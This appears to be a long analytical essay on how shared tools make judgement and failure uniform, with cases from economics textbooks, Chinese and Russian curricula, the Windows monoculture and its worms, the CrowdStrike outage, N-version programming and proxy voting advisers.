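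The resemblance has continued since the end of the Soviet Union. *Clashing narratives about economic inequality in the economic and sociological textbooks* (Weychert and Kopczewski, 2026) reports that most introductory economics courses still use a descendant of Samuelson's book. It compares twelve economics textbooks with three in sociology. The best-selling economics books concentrate on measuring inequality and on the trade-off between equality and efficiency, while the sociology books deal with its history, culture and philosophy. An economics student who also takes sociology will meet a quite different account of inequality, which a second economics textbook probably wouldn't provide.

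Sociology textbooks became alike too, although no author led the market for long. Weychert and Kopczewski cite research showing that from the 1950s to the 1970s, rival authors caught up with each new leader very quickly. Students can therefore be offered much the same book even when a field has several suppliers and the leader changes.

### The fox terrier

Similar content doesn't prove that textbook authors copied one another, because they may have described the same facts. A shared peculiar phrase is better evidence of copying. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould found that author after author compared the size of the earliest known horse, a small animal called *Hyracotherium* or *Eohippus*, to that of a fox terrier. Gould didn't know how big a fox terrier was, nor did anyone he asked, and the textbook writers probably didn't know either.

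Gould traced the comparison to a 1904 magazine article by the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn, who asked readers to imagine the first herds of horses as the size of fox terriers. The comparison was useful then because the breed was popular, but later authors kept it for most of a century as the dog became less familiar. In a 1991 essay, Gould treated the phrase as a sign that authors were copying descriptions from earlier books without looking at the evidence. Unbound's *The Case of the Creeping Fox Terrier Clone* retells the story as a lesson in the danger of accepting a fact and passing it on without checking the source.

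The comparison did little harm. MDWiki's *Eohippus angustidens* gives the animal's shoulder height as about 30 cm, so comparing it to a small dog was not absurd. But copying spreads serious errors as easily as trivial ones, and Prothero (2009), a geologist, noted that textbook authors endlessly recycled the story of fossil horses, often with outdated or incorrect information. A teacher who checked the horse's size in five textbooks would have found that they agreed, but all five might trace back to one sentence in a magazine.

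### A new curriculum in China

Students don't necessarily believe or remember what they read. In 1965 Bach and another economist, Phillip Saunders, found that introductory economics courses had no significant effect on how a sample of high-school social studies teachers did on a simple test of economic understanding. A refined version of the test in 1970 gave only slightly better results. Samuelson's sales figures are therefore a poor guide to how many people came to expect a Soviet victory.

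The best causal evidence that textbooks change beliefs comes from China. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studies a reform that the government designed partly to shape pupils' political views. Provinces introduced new high-school textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. In each province, pupils who entered high school in the year of the change got the new politics books, while those who had entered a year earlier kept the old ones until they left. Every province except Shanghai used the same politics textbooks, one set before the reform and another after it.

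The researchers counted words in the old and new politics textbooks. "Election" rose from 2 uses to 120, "socialism with Chinese characteristics" rose from 4 to 97, and "market economy" fell from 208 to 67. The framework for the college entrance examination changed to match, so pupils had good reason to learn the new material.

In spring 2013 Cantoni and colleagues surveyed 1,954 undergraduates at Peking University, who came from 29 provinces and had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. About 94% picked out the cover of the textbook they should have used. In 13 of the provinces, some students had used the old books and some the new. The researchers compared the change in attitudes between entry years in these provinces with the change over the same years in provinces that did not switch. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between provinces and of changes that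 affected a whole generation.

The table gives the effect of the new curriculum in standard deviations, which measure how much students' answers normally vary. A positive number means a shift toward the views the government wanted, or toward behaviour that matches them.

| Attitude or behaviour | Effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | +0.25 | Yes |
| Sees China as democratic | +0.21 | Yes |
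| Avoids stocks and bonds | +0.21 | Yes |
| Sceptical of free markets | +0.19 | Yes |
| Sees officials as civic-minded and bribery as less common | +0.16 | Yes |
| Doubts ordinary people's political judgement | +0.16 | Borderline |
| Voting and political membership | +0.08 | No |
| Feels Chinese rather than a world citizen | +0.07 | No |
| Feels part of a nation of many ethnic groups | +0.06 | No |
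| Favours protecting the environment | −0.16 | No |

The amount of text on a subject did not determine whether beliefs changed. The new books barely mentioned environmental protection, which may explain why students became no more pro-environment. But the books used the term for the Chinese nation as one ethnic group 100 times, up from once, and students' sense of identity hardly changed.

Students might have been repeating examination answers, so the researchers mostly used questions from existing social surveys, which looked nothing like examination questions. Answers to the questions about trust covered the whole scale, with no clear sign of an approved one. Trust in banks, foreign investors and other non-government bodies did not change, so the new books had not made students more trusting in general. Teaching methods didn't seem to change either.

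Only 18.6% of Peking University's undergraduates answered the first survey, so in 2014 the researchers approached 446 students who hadn't and got answers on paper from 347. Eight of the twelve effects had the same sign as before, but the results for ordinary people's judgement and for political behaviour were quite different, so those two deserve the least weight. Peking University students are also unusual. They studied hard enough to absorb the textbook, which could make the effect larger than elsewhere, but they are reputed to be liberal, which could make it smaller.

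For each belief, the researchers estimated what share of the students who would not otherwise have held it adopted it because of the new curriculum. The median was 8%, and for more than a quarter of the beliefs the share was above 20%. An earlier study of Fox News had found a share of 3% to 8%. The AP's change of wording on immigration also moved readers' views only slightly, but newspaper readers spend much less time on a subject than students who will be tested on it.

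### A shift in belief is not the same as uniformity

Almost all Chinese pupils shared one politics textbook before the reform and a different one after it, so the study compares one common book with another. It shows that a common book can change average opinion, but not that it makes opinions less varied. When students rated their trust in local government from 1 to 5, the most common answer was 3 under both curricula, and the share who gave it fell from 48% under the old curriculum to 45% under the new one.

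By a rough calculation, giving all pupils the same textbook may do little to reduce the variety of their beliefs. Suppose that half of a country's pupils use a book that raises their trust by 0.25 standard deviations and half use one that doesn't. Each group's average is 0.125 standard deviations from the overall average, so the difference between the groups accounts for 0.125², or about 1.5%, of the variation in trust. If every pupil used the same book, the other 98.5% would remain.

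Even so, a small shared shift matters in a large group, because it doesn't cancel out when people vote or somebody averages their opinions. If the state was equally likely to choose either book, the choice would give any two people's errors a correlation of about 0.015. By the formula for the effective number of independent actors, a nation of millions would then be equivalent to no more than about 65 independent people on that question. The actual number would be lower, since people share many other influences.

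### Russia's single history textbook

In 2013 Russia had more than 50 recommended history textbooks. That year Vladimir Putin ordered a single line of books with an official assessment of events, and by 2023 the list had shrunk to three, according to Realnoe Vremya's *New history textbooks*. Since 2023 the last two years of school have used one textbook, by Putin's aide Vladimir Medinsky and the university rector Anatoly Torkunov. Starting in September 2026, all schools were due to use the same series from the fifth grade up, according to Meduza's *How Russia’s school history lessons are reframing Stalin, Gorbachev, and the war* (2026).

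Vladislav Kononov, the official in charge of the project, defends the single textbook as the basis of a shared civic identity and has asked why nobody demands an alternative multiplication table. He says parents may hold any view and discuss it with their children, but pupils who don't learn the names of the war's official heroes from the textbook will fail the state examination.

When all pupils use the same textbook, one revision changes the lesson for all of them. The third edition of Russia's 2023 history textbook, released in 2026, replaced "the United States" with "the collective West" in a passage on Europe's energy, and credited Donald Trump's administration with a "positive role" in peace talks over Ukraine. Meduza's *Russia rewrites its history textbook again* (2026) describes these changes, which the Russian business outlet RBC found by comparing editions. Pupils a year apart will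 have learned different accounts of the same war without choosing between them.

*Новый учебник истории России (2023) как инструмент государственной пропаганды* (2025) found that the account of the West, Ukraine and the war in Russia's 2023 history textbook mirrors that of pro-government media. A pupil who checks the book against state television will probably find that they agree.

Russia is extending standard textbooks to other subjects. The Moscow Times (2025) reported on new ones for Russian language and literature, and Meduza's *Russia unveils ‘History of the Donbas and Novorossiya’ textbook* (2026) describes a social studies textbook for all schools, edited by the former president Dmitry Medvedev. The Moscow Times' *Russia Plans New Economics Textbook Reviving Stalin-Era Ideas* (2026) reports that officials also plan an economics textbook for university students of sociology, political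 science and history, which will cover Stalin's economic ideas but leave out the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. None of these reports measures what pupils believe, and the Chinese results suggest that some of the lessons will influence pupils much more than others.

### What a common book is good for, and what limits it

A common textbook can be much better than the books it replaces. When Samuelson began writing, the existing books were about 15 years out of date. Some of their authors had kept teaching that markets correct themselves while 5,000 American banks were failing. A standard book can also be cheaper. The Russian education minister put the price of the new history textbooks at 209 rubles, compared with about 1,000 for earlier ones. Cantoni and colleagues write that shared beliefs may reduce friction and help people coordinate. The new Chinese books also made students more aware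 that their country holds elections for village heads and people's congresses.

Corrections to a standard textbook also reach everybody at once, but some people can get them more easily than others. New Dosh's *In the new year, a history textbook with corrected facts* reported that the Russian textbook's authors promised to quickly rewrite its account of the Soviet deportation of Caucasian peoples after the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov objected to it. Teachers have less power. Kononov said they had sent few comments, with only 15 pages of feedback on the ninth-grade book. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia Is Rewriting School History Textbooks Again* (2026) says that some teachers sent dozens of pages on a single book. Ukraine has an interest in making this claim because it is at war with Russia, and Kononov has an interest in denying it.

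Teachers can still add what the textbook leaves out. The historian Alexander Chubaryan has urged them to present more than one point of view, because pupils will find others on the internet anyway, according to Realnoe Vremya's *‘A textbook is not a monograph’*. Other sources seem to broaden opinion, but they may not weaken the textbook's influence. Chinese students who followed foreign media, or whose parents belonged to the Communist Party, had different political attitudes from their classmates, but the new curriculum changed both groups' attitudes by about the same amount.

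Dissent can also grow among people who learned from the same book. In the late 1960s American students and young economists began to attack Samuelson's account of capitalism for ignoring class and exploitation. His textbook, *Economics*, was the obvious target because so many courses used it. Samuelson revised it to take account of their criticisms, but didn't win them over. A two-volume *Anti-Samuelson* was available in English in 1977.

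## What did the dominance of Windows show about common failure?

Chinese students who had studied the same politics textbook still gave a range of answers to questions about politics, but two computers running the same program respond to the same input in the same way. A flaw in the program is therefore a flaw in both. By 2003, more than nine in ten personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows operating system, the software that controls a computer and runs its other programs. Some security experts compared these computers to a field planted with a single crop.

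### From cornfields to computers

In 1970 a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop. Farmers had bought their seed from many companies, but most of the hybrids on sale carried the same inherited trait. The trait saved seed companies the work of removing the plants' tassels, but it also made the plants highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus. A farmer who switched brands therefore usually got seed with the same weakness.

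*Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) made a similar argument about computers. An ecosystem that loses its variety becomes more vulnerable to fire, pests and disease. Computer manufacturers nevertheless try to make every copy of a product identical, because identical copies behave predictably and are easier to distribute and repair. But anyone who finds a way into one computer has found a way into every other with the same configuration. If attackers had to write a new attack for each machine, only sites with valuable information would be worth the trouble. Observers had noticed the benefit of variety in 1989, after only a few types of machine were infected by an early internet worm, a program that copies itself between computers over a network.

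### The 2003 report

In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security experts used this concern to make a case against Microsoft, whose market share one estimate put above 97% (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They argued that nearly all computers therefore had the same flaws, and an attack that worked on one would work on the rest. Each infected computer could then attack others, so one intrusion could grow into a "cascade failure".

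Spare machines don't protect against this. A company with two identical servers can keep running if a disk breaks in one of them, but a worm that can enter the first can also enter the second. Geer and colleagues concluded that only different kinds of machine would limit the damage, just as a farmer who grows several crops doesn't lose them all to one blight.

Geer and colleagues argued that lock-in kept users from spreading the risk by switching to other systems. Microsoft tied Windows and its applications closely together through connections that it did not fully document and could change at will, so rivals struggled to replace any single part. Anyone who exchanged documents with users of Microsoft Office also needed Office. Each user therefore had a good reason to choose the same software as everybody else, even though this increased the risk for all of them.

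They also argued that this close integration made Windows more complex and so more prone to flaws. Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competitors'. Using the rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of code size, they inferred that Microsoft's systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This is the weakest step in the argument because it assumes the number of flaws grows with complexity instead of counting them.

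Geer and colleagues wanted governments to stop any operating system from running on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. They also proposed that Microsoft publish the specifications of its main software and offer Office on rival systems.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association published the report, with an introduction accusing Microsoft of illegally shutting out competitors. *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* (Ward, 2003) described the association as a long-time opponent of Microsoft whose members included Oracle, Sun and America Online. The experts denied that this had influenced them, and their main argument doesn't depend on Microsoft's conduct. One of them, Perry Metzger, told reporters that the problem would be the same if every machine ran Apple's Mac OS X.

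Daniel Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security firm @stake after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Geer later wrote in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* that the seven had invented nothing and only put the argument in one place. He thought Forrest had probably been the first to use the word "monoculture" in this sense.

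### The worms

By the time the report appeared, two large worms had already struck that year. One of them, Slammer, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected at least 75,000 computers and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It contained no instructions to do damage, but its copies flooded networks. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and emergency call handlers in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals.

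The numbers in the study show how much a smaller pool of identical machines would have helped. Slammer picked internet addresses at random and sent a copy of itself to each. Early in the outbreak, an infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second, out of roughly 4.3 billion. If N machines have the flaw, the number of infected machines at first doubles every

0.69 × 4.3 billion / (4,000 × N) seconds

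where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. For 75,000 machines this gives about 10 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), an earlier account by the same researchers, reported 8.5 seconds. The table applies the formula to smaller populations and follows each outbreak from one infected machine until it has reached 90% of the vulnerable ones.

| Vulnerable machines | Doubling time | Time to infect 90% |
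|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 37,500 | 20 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 20,000 | 37 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 12,000 | 62 seconds | 17 minutes |

The real worm took longer than three minutes because its own traffic clogged the network. Halving the number of vulnerable machines would have halved the number of victims but given people only a few more minutes to react. Network managers began to block the worm within the hour, long after it had reached almost every machine it could. Diversity limits how many machines a fast worm can infect, but does little to give people time to stop it.

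Slammer doesn't fit the case against Windows well. It attacked a database program, and the number of machines it infected was less than a thousandth of the 200 million personal computers that Geer assumed in 2005. Microsoft had released a patch, a small update that closes a flaw, six months earlier. The victims all ran the same software, and none of them had updated it.

The Blaster worm, which began spreading on 11 August 2003, fits the argument better because it attacked Windows itself. It infected more than 100,000 machines in its first week, although Microsoft had published a patch 26 days earlier. Its remnants were still spreading a year later.

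Moore and colleagues warned that using less popular software was ceasing to protect people from attack, because a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 computers in under an hour. The Witty worm confirmed this in March 2004, when it attacked people running firewalls and other security products from a much smaller company, Internet Security Systems. Witty appeared the day after the company announced the flaw it exploited. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimated that only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable and found that Witty had infected most of them within 45 minutes. It also overwrote random parts of their hard drives.

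The Witty worm shows that a small market share does little to protect a program, but not that rival operating systems are as exposed as Windows. According to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), the vulnerable machines were all Windows computers running the security company's software.

### A faulty update in 2024

The most disruptive common failure of Windows machines involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to Falcon, its anti-malware product. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* (2024) reports that the update crashed the Windows machines that received it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, or under 1% of all Windows machines. That is more than a hundred times as many as Slammer is known to have infected.

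Microsoft said the disruption was so large because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services. The outage halted airline services and disrupted health care and government agencies, and its effects lasted into the following week, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. A tool's share of all computers is therefore a poor measure of the danger, which depends on how many airlines or hospitals would stop if the tool failed and whether others could take over their work.

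The 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed would have done little to reveal this weakness. A regulator who counted operating systems would have seen Windows everywhere, but could have missed a security product on a small minority of the machines. Even an industry that split its computers equally between two operating systems could have bought the same security product for both.

Automatic updates are meant to prevent the delays that left so many machines open to Slammer and Blaster, but they also delivered CrowdStrike's mistake to its customers almost at once. A supplier can reduce this risk without changing its product by sending each update to a few machines first and waiting to see whether they crash. The machines still end up running the same software, but they don't all get it at the same time.

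### The case for a single system

Most organisations kept Windows. Ten days after the 2003 report, the chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security faced questions in Congress about monoculture, but the department still ended up with more than 200,000 Microsoft desktops. eWeek found that Windows still had about 97% of the market in 2006. After Slammer disrupted Continental Airlines, its director of information security, Andre Gold, considered using several systems but concluded that specialist staff for each one would cost too much.

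The cost of running two systems also affects security, because an organisation that pays for two sets of experts can afford less skill in each. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and one of the seven experts of 2003, came to give this more weight. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he argued that one system locked down by experts is far safer than two run by less skilled administrators.

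Schneier also thought the comparison with farming exaggerated how alike computers are. The potatoes that rotted in Ireland in the 1840s were genetically identical. Computers with the same operating system have different firewalls, settings, updates and antivirus programs, which is why the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of the more than a billion computers it could have reached. Using two operating systems also adds very little variety compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America. Philosophers have since raised other doubts about the comparison.

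A mixed network may even be easier to break into. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance in a given year of finding a way into any one operating system. If the whole network uses one system, the attacker has a 10% chance of reaching every machine. If half the network uses a second system with unrelated flaws, the attacker has a 19% chance of getting into at least one half and a 1% chance of getting into both. These are the same figures as for the junior and senior tranches on two independent loans.

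Whether a mixed network is safer depends on how its machines are connected. If they trust one another, so that an intruder can easily move between them, the mixed network is almost twice as likely to be compromised as a uniform one. If either half can do the essential work alone and keep out an intruder who has entered the other, the chance of a complete failure drops from 10% to 1%. Much of the disagreement between the 2003 report and its critics comes from this difference. Geer and colleagues were worried about society losing all its computers at once, while a company's security manager worries about an intruder getting in anywhere.

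The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to give its desktop computers almost identical software. Two Cornell computer scientists, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not the Schneier of the 2003 report), assembled a group of experts in October 2007 to study the risks. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, distinguished three kinds of attack:

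| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of identical machines |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up the computer | Helps defenders, because experts can prepare one safe setup |
| Technology | Flaws in the software itself | Helps attackers, because every machine has the same flaws |
| Trust | Machines' trust in their neighbours | Helps defenders, because a mixed network offers more ways in |

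The experts believed configuration attacks were the most common and advised the Air Force to go ahead. They had no data on how common each kind of attack was, but thought the National Security Agency probably did. They expected attackers to move to flaws in the software once the easy mistakes were gone, so they recommended a way to make identical programs differ.

### Diversity inside one product

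A common attack on software, the buffer overflow, sends a program more data than it has set aside memory for. The surplus spills into neighbouring memory, where it can replace the address of the next instruction to run with the address of hostile instructions. The attacker has to know where things are in memory, and they are usually in the same places in identical copies of a program.

Forrest and colleagues had shown in 1997 how to take this knowledge away. They modified a compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. Whenever a program set aside a block of more than 16 bytes for temporary data, the compiler added between 8 and 64 extra bytes, chosen at random in steps of 8. Each compiled copy did the same job with a different memory layout. The change defeated a known attack on a Linux printing program and barely affected the speed of the two programs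 they tested. Because there were only eight possible sizes, an attack that depended on one of them would still succeed on about one machine in eight.

Microsoft announced in 2006 that its next operating system, Windows Vista, would place key data at random positions in memory. eWeek expected this to block most of the buffer overflow methods used in about two-thirds of worm attacks. Geer told the magazine it was "total vindication". In less than three years the idea had gone, in Geer's words, "from something you can get fired for" to a government research priority and a Microsoft product plan.

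Vista supported Geer and colleagues' diagnosis more than their remedy. They had wanted less reliance on Microsoft, but Microsoft instead made copies of its own software differ from one another. By the end of 2005 Geer saw two consistent strategies, either to embrace a monoculture and manage its risks uniformly, or to abandon it in order to survive. Few organisations had chosen the second. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) argued that a monoculture combined with automatic diversity was a very sensible defence. With that combination, users in effect no longer had to choose between Geer's strategies, because they could buy one product and still get some of the benefit of many.

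Experts at the Air Force workshop noted that random layouts defeat an attack only with some probability, and usually by crashing the program. That is acceptable for a machine that holds secrets but not for one that must keep running. In 2007 Vista randomised the operating system but not yet other companies' applications. Randomisation also changes where a program keeps its data but not its logic, so every copy still makes the same logical errors. It couldn't have protected airlines from an update that crashed Falcon without any attack.

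### Twenty-seven versions of one program

To avoid shared errors of logic, an engineer can ask several programmers to write the same program separately, run all the versions together and accept the majority answer. Engineers call this N-version programming. Aircraft and railways were using it by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 used two separate programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Swedish railways around Gothenburg switched signals to red when two programs gave different results. Both precautions fail if the two programs make the same mistake.

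Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions, most of them geometrical, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

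Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs made no errors, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and in two cases eight failed together. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that about 127 shared failures would have been expected if the failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, where 2.33 would have been enough at the confidence level they chose.

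Their counts can also show what the shared failures cost. The average correlation between two programs' failures works out at only about 0.018. By the formula for the effective number of independent actors, the 27 programs are still worth about 18 independent ones. Voting looks much worse. Take every possible group of three programs, and suppose that the group fails whenever two or more of its members do:

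| | Average failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Three programs voting, if failures were independent | 1 |
| Three programs voting, from the actual failures | 37 |

This small correlation has a large effect because the failures are rare. The chance that two programs both fail is p² + r × p(1 − p), the same formula as for the loans behind a senior tranche. Here p is about 0.0007, so the first term gives about 0.5 joint failures per million cases, and the second, which comes from the correlation, gives about 12.6. Voting still cut failures by a factor of 19, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred.

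The programmers worked separately but made some of the same errors, because they faced the same problem and understood it in much the same way. Four of the 27 compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the results differed. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees counts as well as an angle of zero. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts had been hardest, the programmers gave very similar answers.

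About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may raise this proportion, since compilers and tests easily catch careless slips but not misunderstandings that many people share. They doubted that the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. A common education at one university can't be the whole explanation either, because all the shared faults in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities where the programs were written.

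Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment had limits. It covered one problem, the programs were short, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their studies, though the most experienced one also made several of the common mistakes. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it was useless.

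*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs that AI coding agents wrote from the same specification. The 48 versions, written in three programming languages by several companies' models, shared 429 failures, when independence predicted about 115. Other tests of separately trained AI models have also found more shared failures than independence predicts. Voting among three versions cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million, a smaller gain than with the students' programs. Unlike Knight and Leveson, the researchers traced many of the shared failures to places where the specification was ambiguous or especially hard.

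### What Windows did not make alike

Windows made machines fail together without necessarily making their owners think alike. Two newspapers could write opposing editorials on identical Windows computers, whereas two papers that printed the same AP dispatch gave their readers the same words. The owners all chose Windows, but cost and compatibility explain that choice well enough, and it didn't involve adopting Microsoft's opinion on anything.

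CrowdStrike's customers came closer to delegating their judgement, because they let a supplier decide which software was dangerous. If the update had wrongly identified a harmless program as a threat, they would all have made the same error of judgement. Instead, the update crashed their computers, so they knew within minutes that something was wrong, whereas investors who had accepted a mistaken AAA rating could hold the security for years before they found out.

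The 27 programmers worked separately, and no common product dictated their reasoning, yet several made the same mistakes about angles. An organisation that replaced Windows with software from several suppliers would have removed one cause of common failure, but the suppliers' programmers could still have misunderstood the same thing.

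## When does a shared tool erode independent judgement?

A shared tool isn't enough to make actors alike. The small Michigan newspapers that Stempel studied chose from the same wire stories but printed mostly different ones. Actors can also become alike without a shared tool, as the 27 programmers in the anti-missile experiment did when they made some of the same mistakes. Comparing the five cases helps to show what else matters.

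| | News agencies | Credit ratings | Risk models | Textbooks | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users share | Dispatches and a daily list of big stories | Grades from three agencies | A measure of risk and a limit based on it | One book, or close imitations | One operating system |
| Who requires it | Nobody | Regulators of banks, insurers and brokers | Bank supervisors | The state in China and Russia, nobody in America | Nobody |
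| Cost of deviating | Paying for one's own reporters | Extra capital or lower returns | Supervisors' penalties | A failed examination, or little for an American lecturer | Incompatible files, extra staff |
| What became uniform | The mix of subjects and the wording of big stories | Holdings of AAA mortgage debt | The timing of some sales | Lessons and, slightly, average beliefs | Technical flaws |
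| What users or others lost | A second check on errors | Separate judgements of mortgage risk | Buyers when prices fell | Rival accounts | Protection against simultaneous failure |
| What they gained | Cheap foreign news, less partisanship | Cheap research | Comparable capital figures | Cheaper, more up-to-date books | Compatibility, concentrated expertise |

Each user of a shared tool got most of the gains immediately. A newspaper that joined the AP got more foreign news the next day, whatever other papers did. The losses appeared only after many others had made the same choice, and they often fell on people who hadn't chosen the tool, such as newspaper readers or the passengers stranded by CrowdStrike's update. No single user had much reason to consider these losses.

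### Six candidate conditions

A shared tool is likely to erode independent judgement more when it gives users a conclusion than when it gives them raw material for reaching their own. Credit ratings fit this well, since many buyers took AAA to mean safe and did not investigate further. The news wire fits less well. It supplied raw material, and editors chose freely among its dispatches, but Whitney and Becker found that their choices followed the wire's mix of subjects. A supplier of raw material still decides how much of each kind to send, and users may accept that decision without noticing it.

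**Being wrong together is safer.** John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is better for reputation "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled this idea in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment, and nobody, including the managers, knows whether either is able. Able managers receive the same useful information, because it concerns the same facts, while the others receive noise. Disagreement therefore means that at least one manager probably isn't able, so employers learn from whether the managers agreed as well as from whether they were right.

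Suppose that half of all managers are able, that an able manager's information is right 80% of the time, and that a less able manager's is right half the time. If employers expect both managers to act on their own information, they should put the chance that the second one is able at:

| Second manager's choice | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
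| Different from the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

A manager who is wrong loses hardly any standing if others made the same mistake, but loses most of it if wrong alone. Suppose the second manager's information contradicts the first manager's choice, which makes each equally likely to be right. The second manager's rating averages 33% after dissenting and 56% after imitating, so the second manager copies the first and that information is lost.

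The editors Breed studied, who could defend their choices by pointing to New York's, behaved much like this. The quantitative funds of August 2007 are harder to explain this way. A fund makes money from trades its rivals haven't found, so each had a strong reason to be different, yet they ended up with similar positions.

A shared tool may erode independent judgement more when rules require its use. The best evidence comes from American insurance regulation. Insurers became much less likely to sell downgraded mortgage securities once regulators stopped using credit ratings to set how much capital insurers had to hold against them. But a rule can require a method without producing the same answers. Supervisors told banks to calculate value at risk (VaR), and the banks' models still gave widely different results for the same portfolio. Similarity can also arise without a rule, as it did among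 American economics textbooks.

A shared tool can erode independent judgement when its users can no longer check it. Buyers of subprime securities had little to test the ratings against, although First Pacific's analyst found the main weakness. Economics textbooks are a clearer exception, because any reader could have spotted the contradiction in the Soviet figures by comparing two editions. Lecturers had nothing to gain from checking, so the condition should probably also cover users who can check but have no reason to.

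Risk limits are the best example of a shared tool whose users' reactions affect one another, because one firm's forced sales can set off more at other firms. CrowdStrike's update caused harm without such feedback; the machines crashed together only because they had received the same file. Feedback seems to determine how far a common mistake spreads and how much damage it does, more than whether users make it.

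A shared tool is more likely to erode independent judgement when there are **few suppliers, or the suppliers are themselves alike**. The three big rating agencies used versions of one statistical model, so a second opinion added little. The newspapers Stempel studied fit this pattern less well. They had very few suppliers, but the wire carried far more than any of them could print, so they still had room to choose.

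No condition holds in every case, and several cases meet most of the conditions, so five cases are too few to show which conditions matter most. The conditions also came from these cases, so the same cases can't be used to test them.

### A test on shareholder votes

Shareholders vote every year on directors, executives' pay and other proposals. A large fund may own shares in thousands of companies, and instead of studying every proposal, it can buy voting recommendations from a firm called a proxy adviser. Shu, in *The proxy advisory industry*, inferred each mutual fund's adviser from the format of its filings. In 2021 Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) had 48% of the American market, measured by the assets of the funds it advised, and Glass Lewis had 42%.

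Regulation helped create the demand for proxy advisors. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) begins with a 1974 law that made voting part of a pension manager's duty to the plan's members. In 2003 the SEC required investment advisers to adopt written voting policies and mutual funds to publish all their votes. Most funds found it too expensive to research thousands of companies themselves.

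Five of the six conditions seem to hold. The advisers sell verdicts, rules encourage funds to vote, two suppliers have most of the market, the votes combine into a single result, and a small fund has nobody to check the advice. The exception is safety in numbers, because few savers learn how their fund voted on a particular director. If the conditions are right, we should find that small funds follow the advisers closely and that funds with large research staffs do so much less.

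The simplest measure is how often investors vote with an adviser. Paul Rose found 114 institutions, managing $5 trillion, that voted with ISS or Glass Lewis at least 99.5% of the time in 2020. That rate can still include some independent judgement, because about 95% of the items on a ballot are routine and almost everyone agrees on them. An investor who followed the advice on every routine item could reject it on one contested item in ten and still reach 99.5%. Even so, blindly following an adviser seems to have become more common. *Proxy Advice Industry and Its Growing Influence*, Shu's 2020 letter to the SEC, reported that the share of ISS's customers who did so rose from 12% in 2006 to 23% in 2017.

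The largest investors often vote differently from ISS. In the 2016 and 2017 voting seasons, ISS supported over 70% of shareholders' proposals, while four of the largest asset managers supported between 14% and 33% of them. In another study that Lux and colleagues describe, index funds sided with management 55.5% of the time when ISS and management disagreed. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which together cast about a quarter of the votes at America's 500 largest listed companies, sided with management even more often. These firms have their own voting teams, but they also depend on good relations with companies, and some want those companies' pension business. Voting differently from ISS therefore doesn't prove that they have better judgement.

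### Influence or shared opinion?

Among 713 institutions, average support for pay plans was 95.3% when ISS approved them and 67.6% when it did not. But a bad pay plan would lose votes even without ISS. This is the same problem of common facts, and researchers have tried several ways around it.

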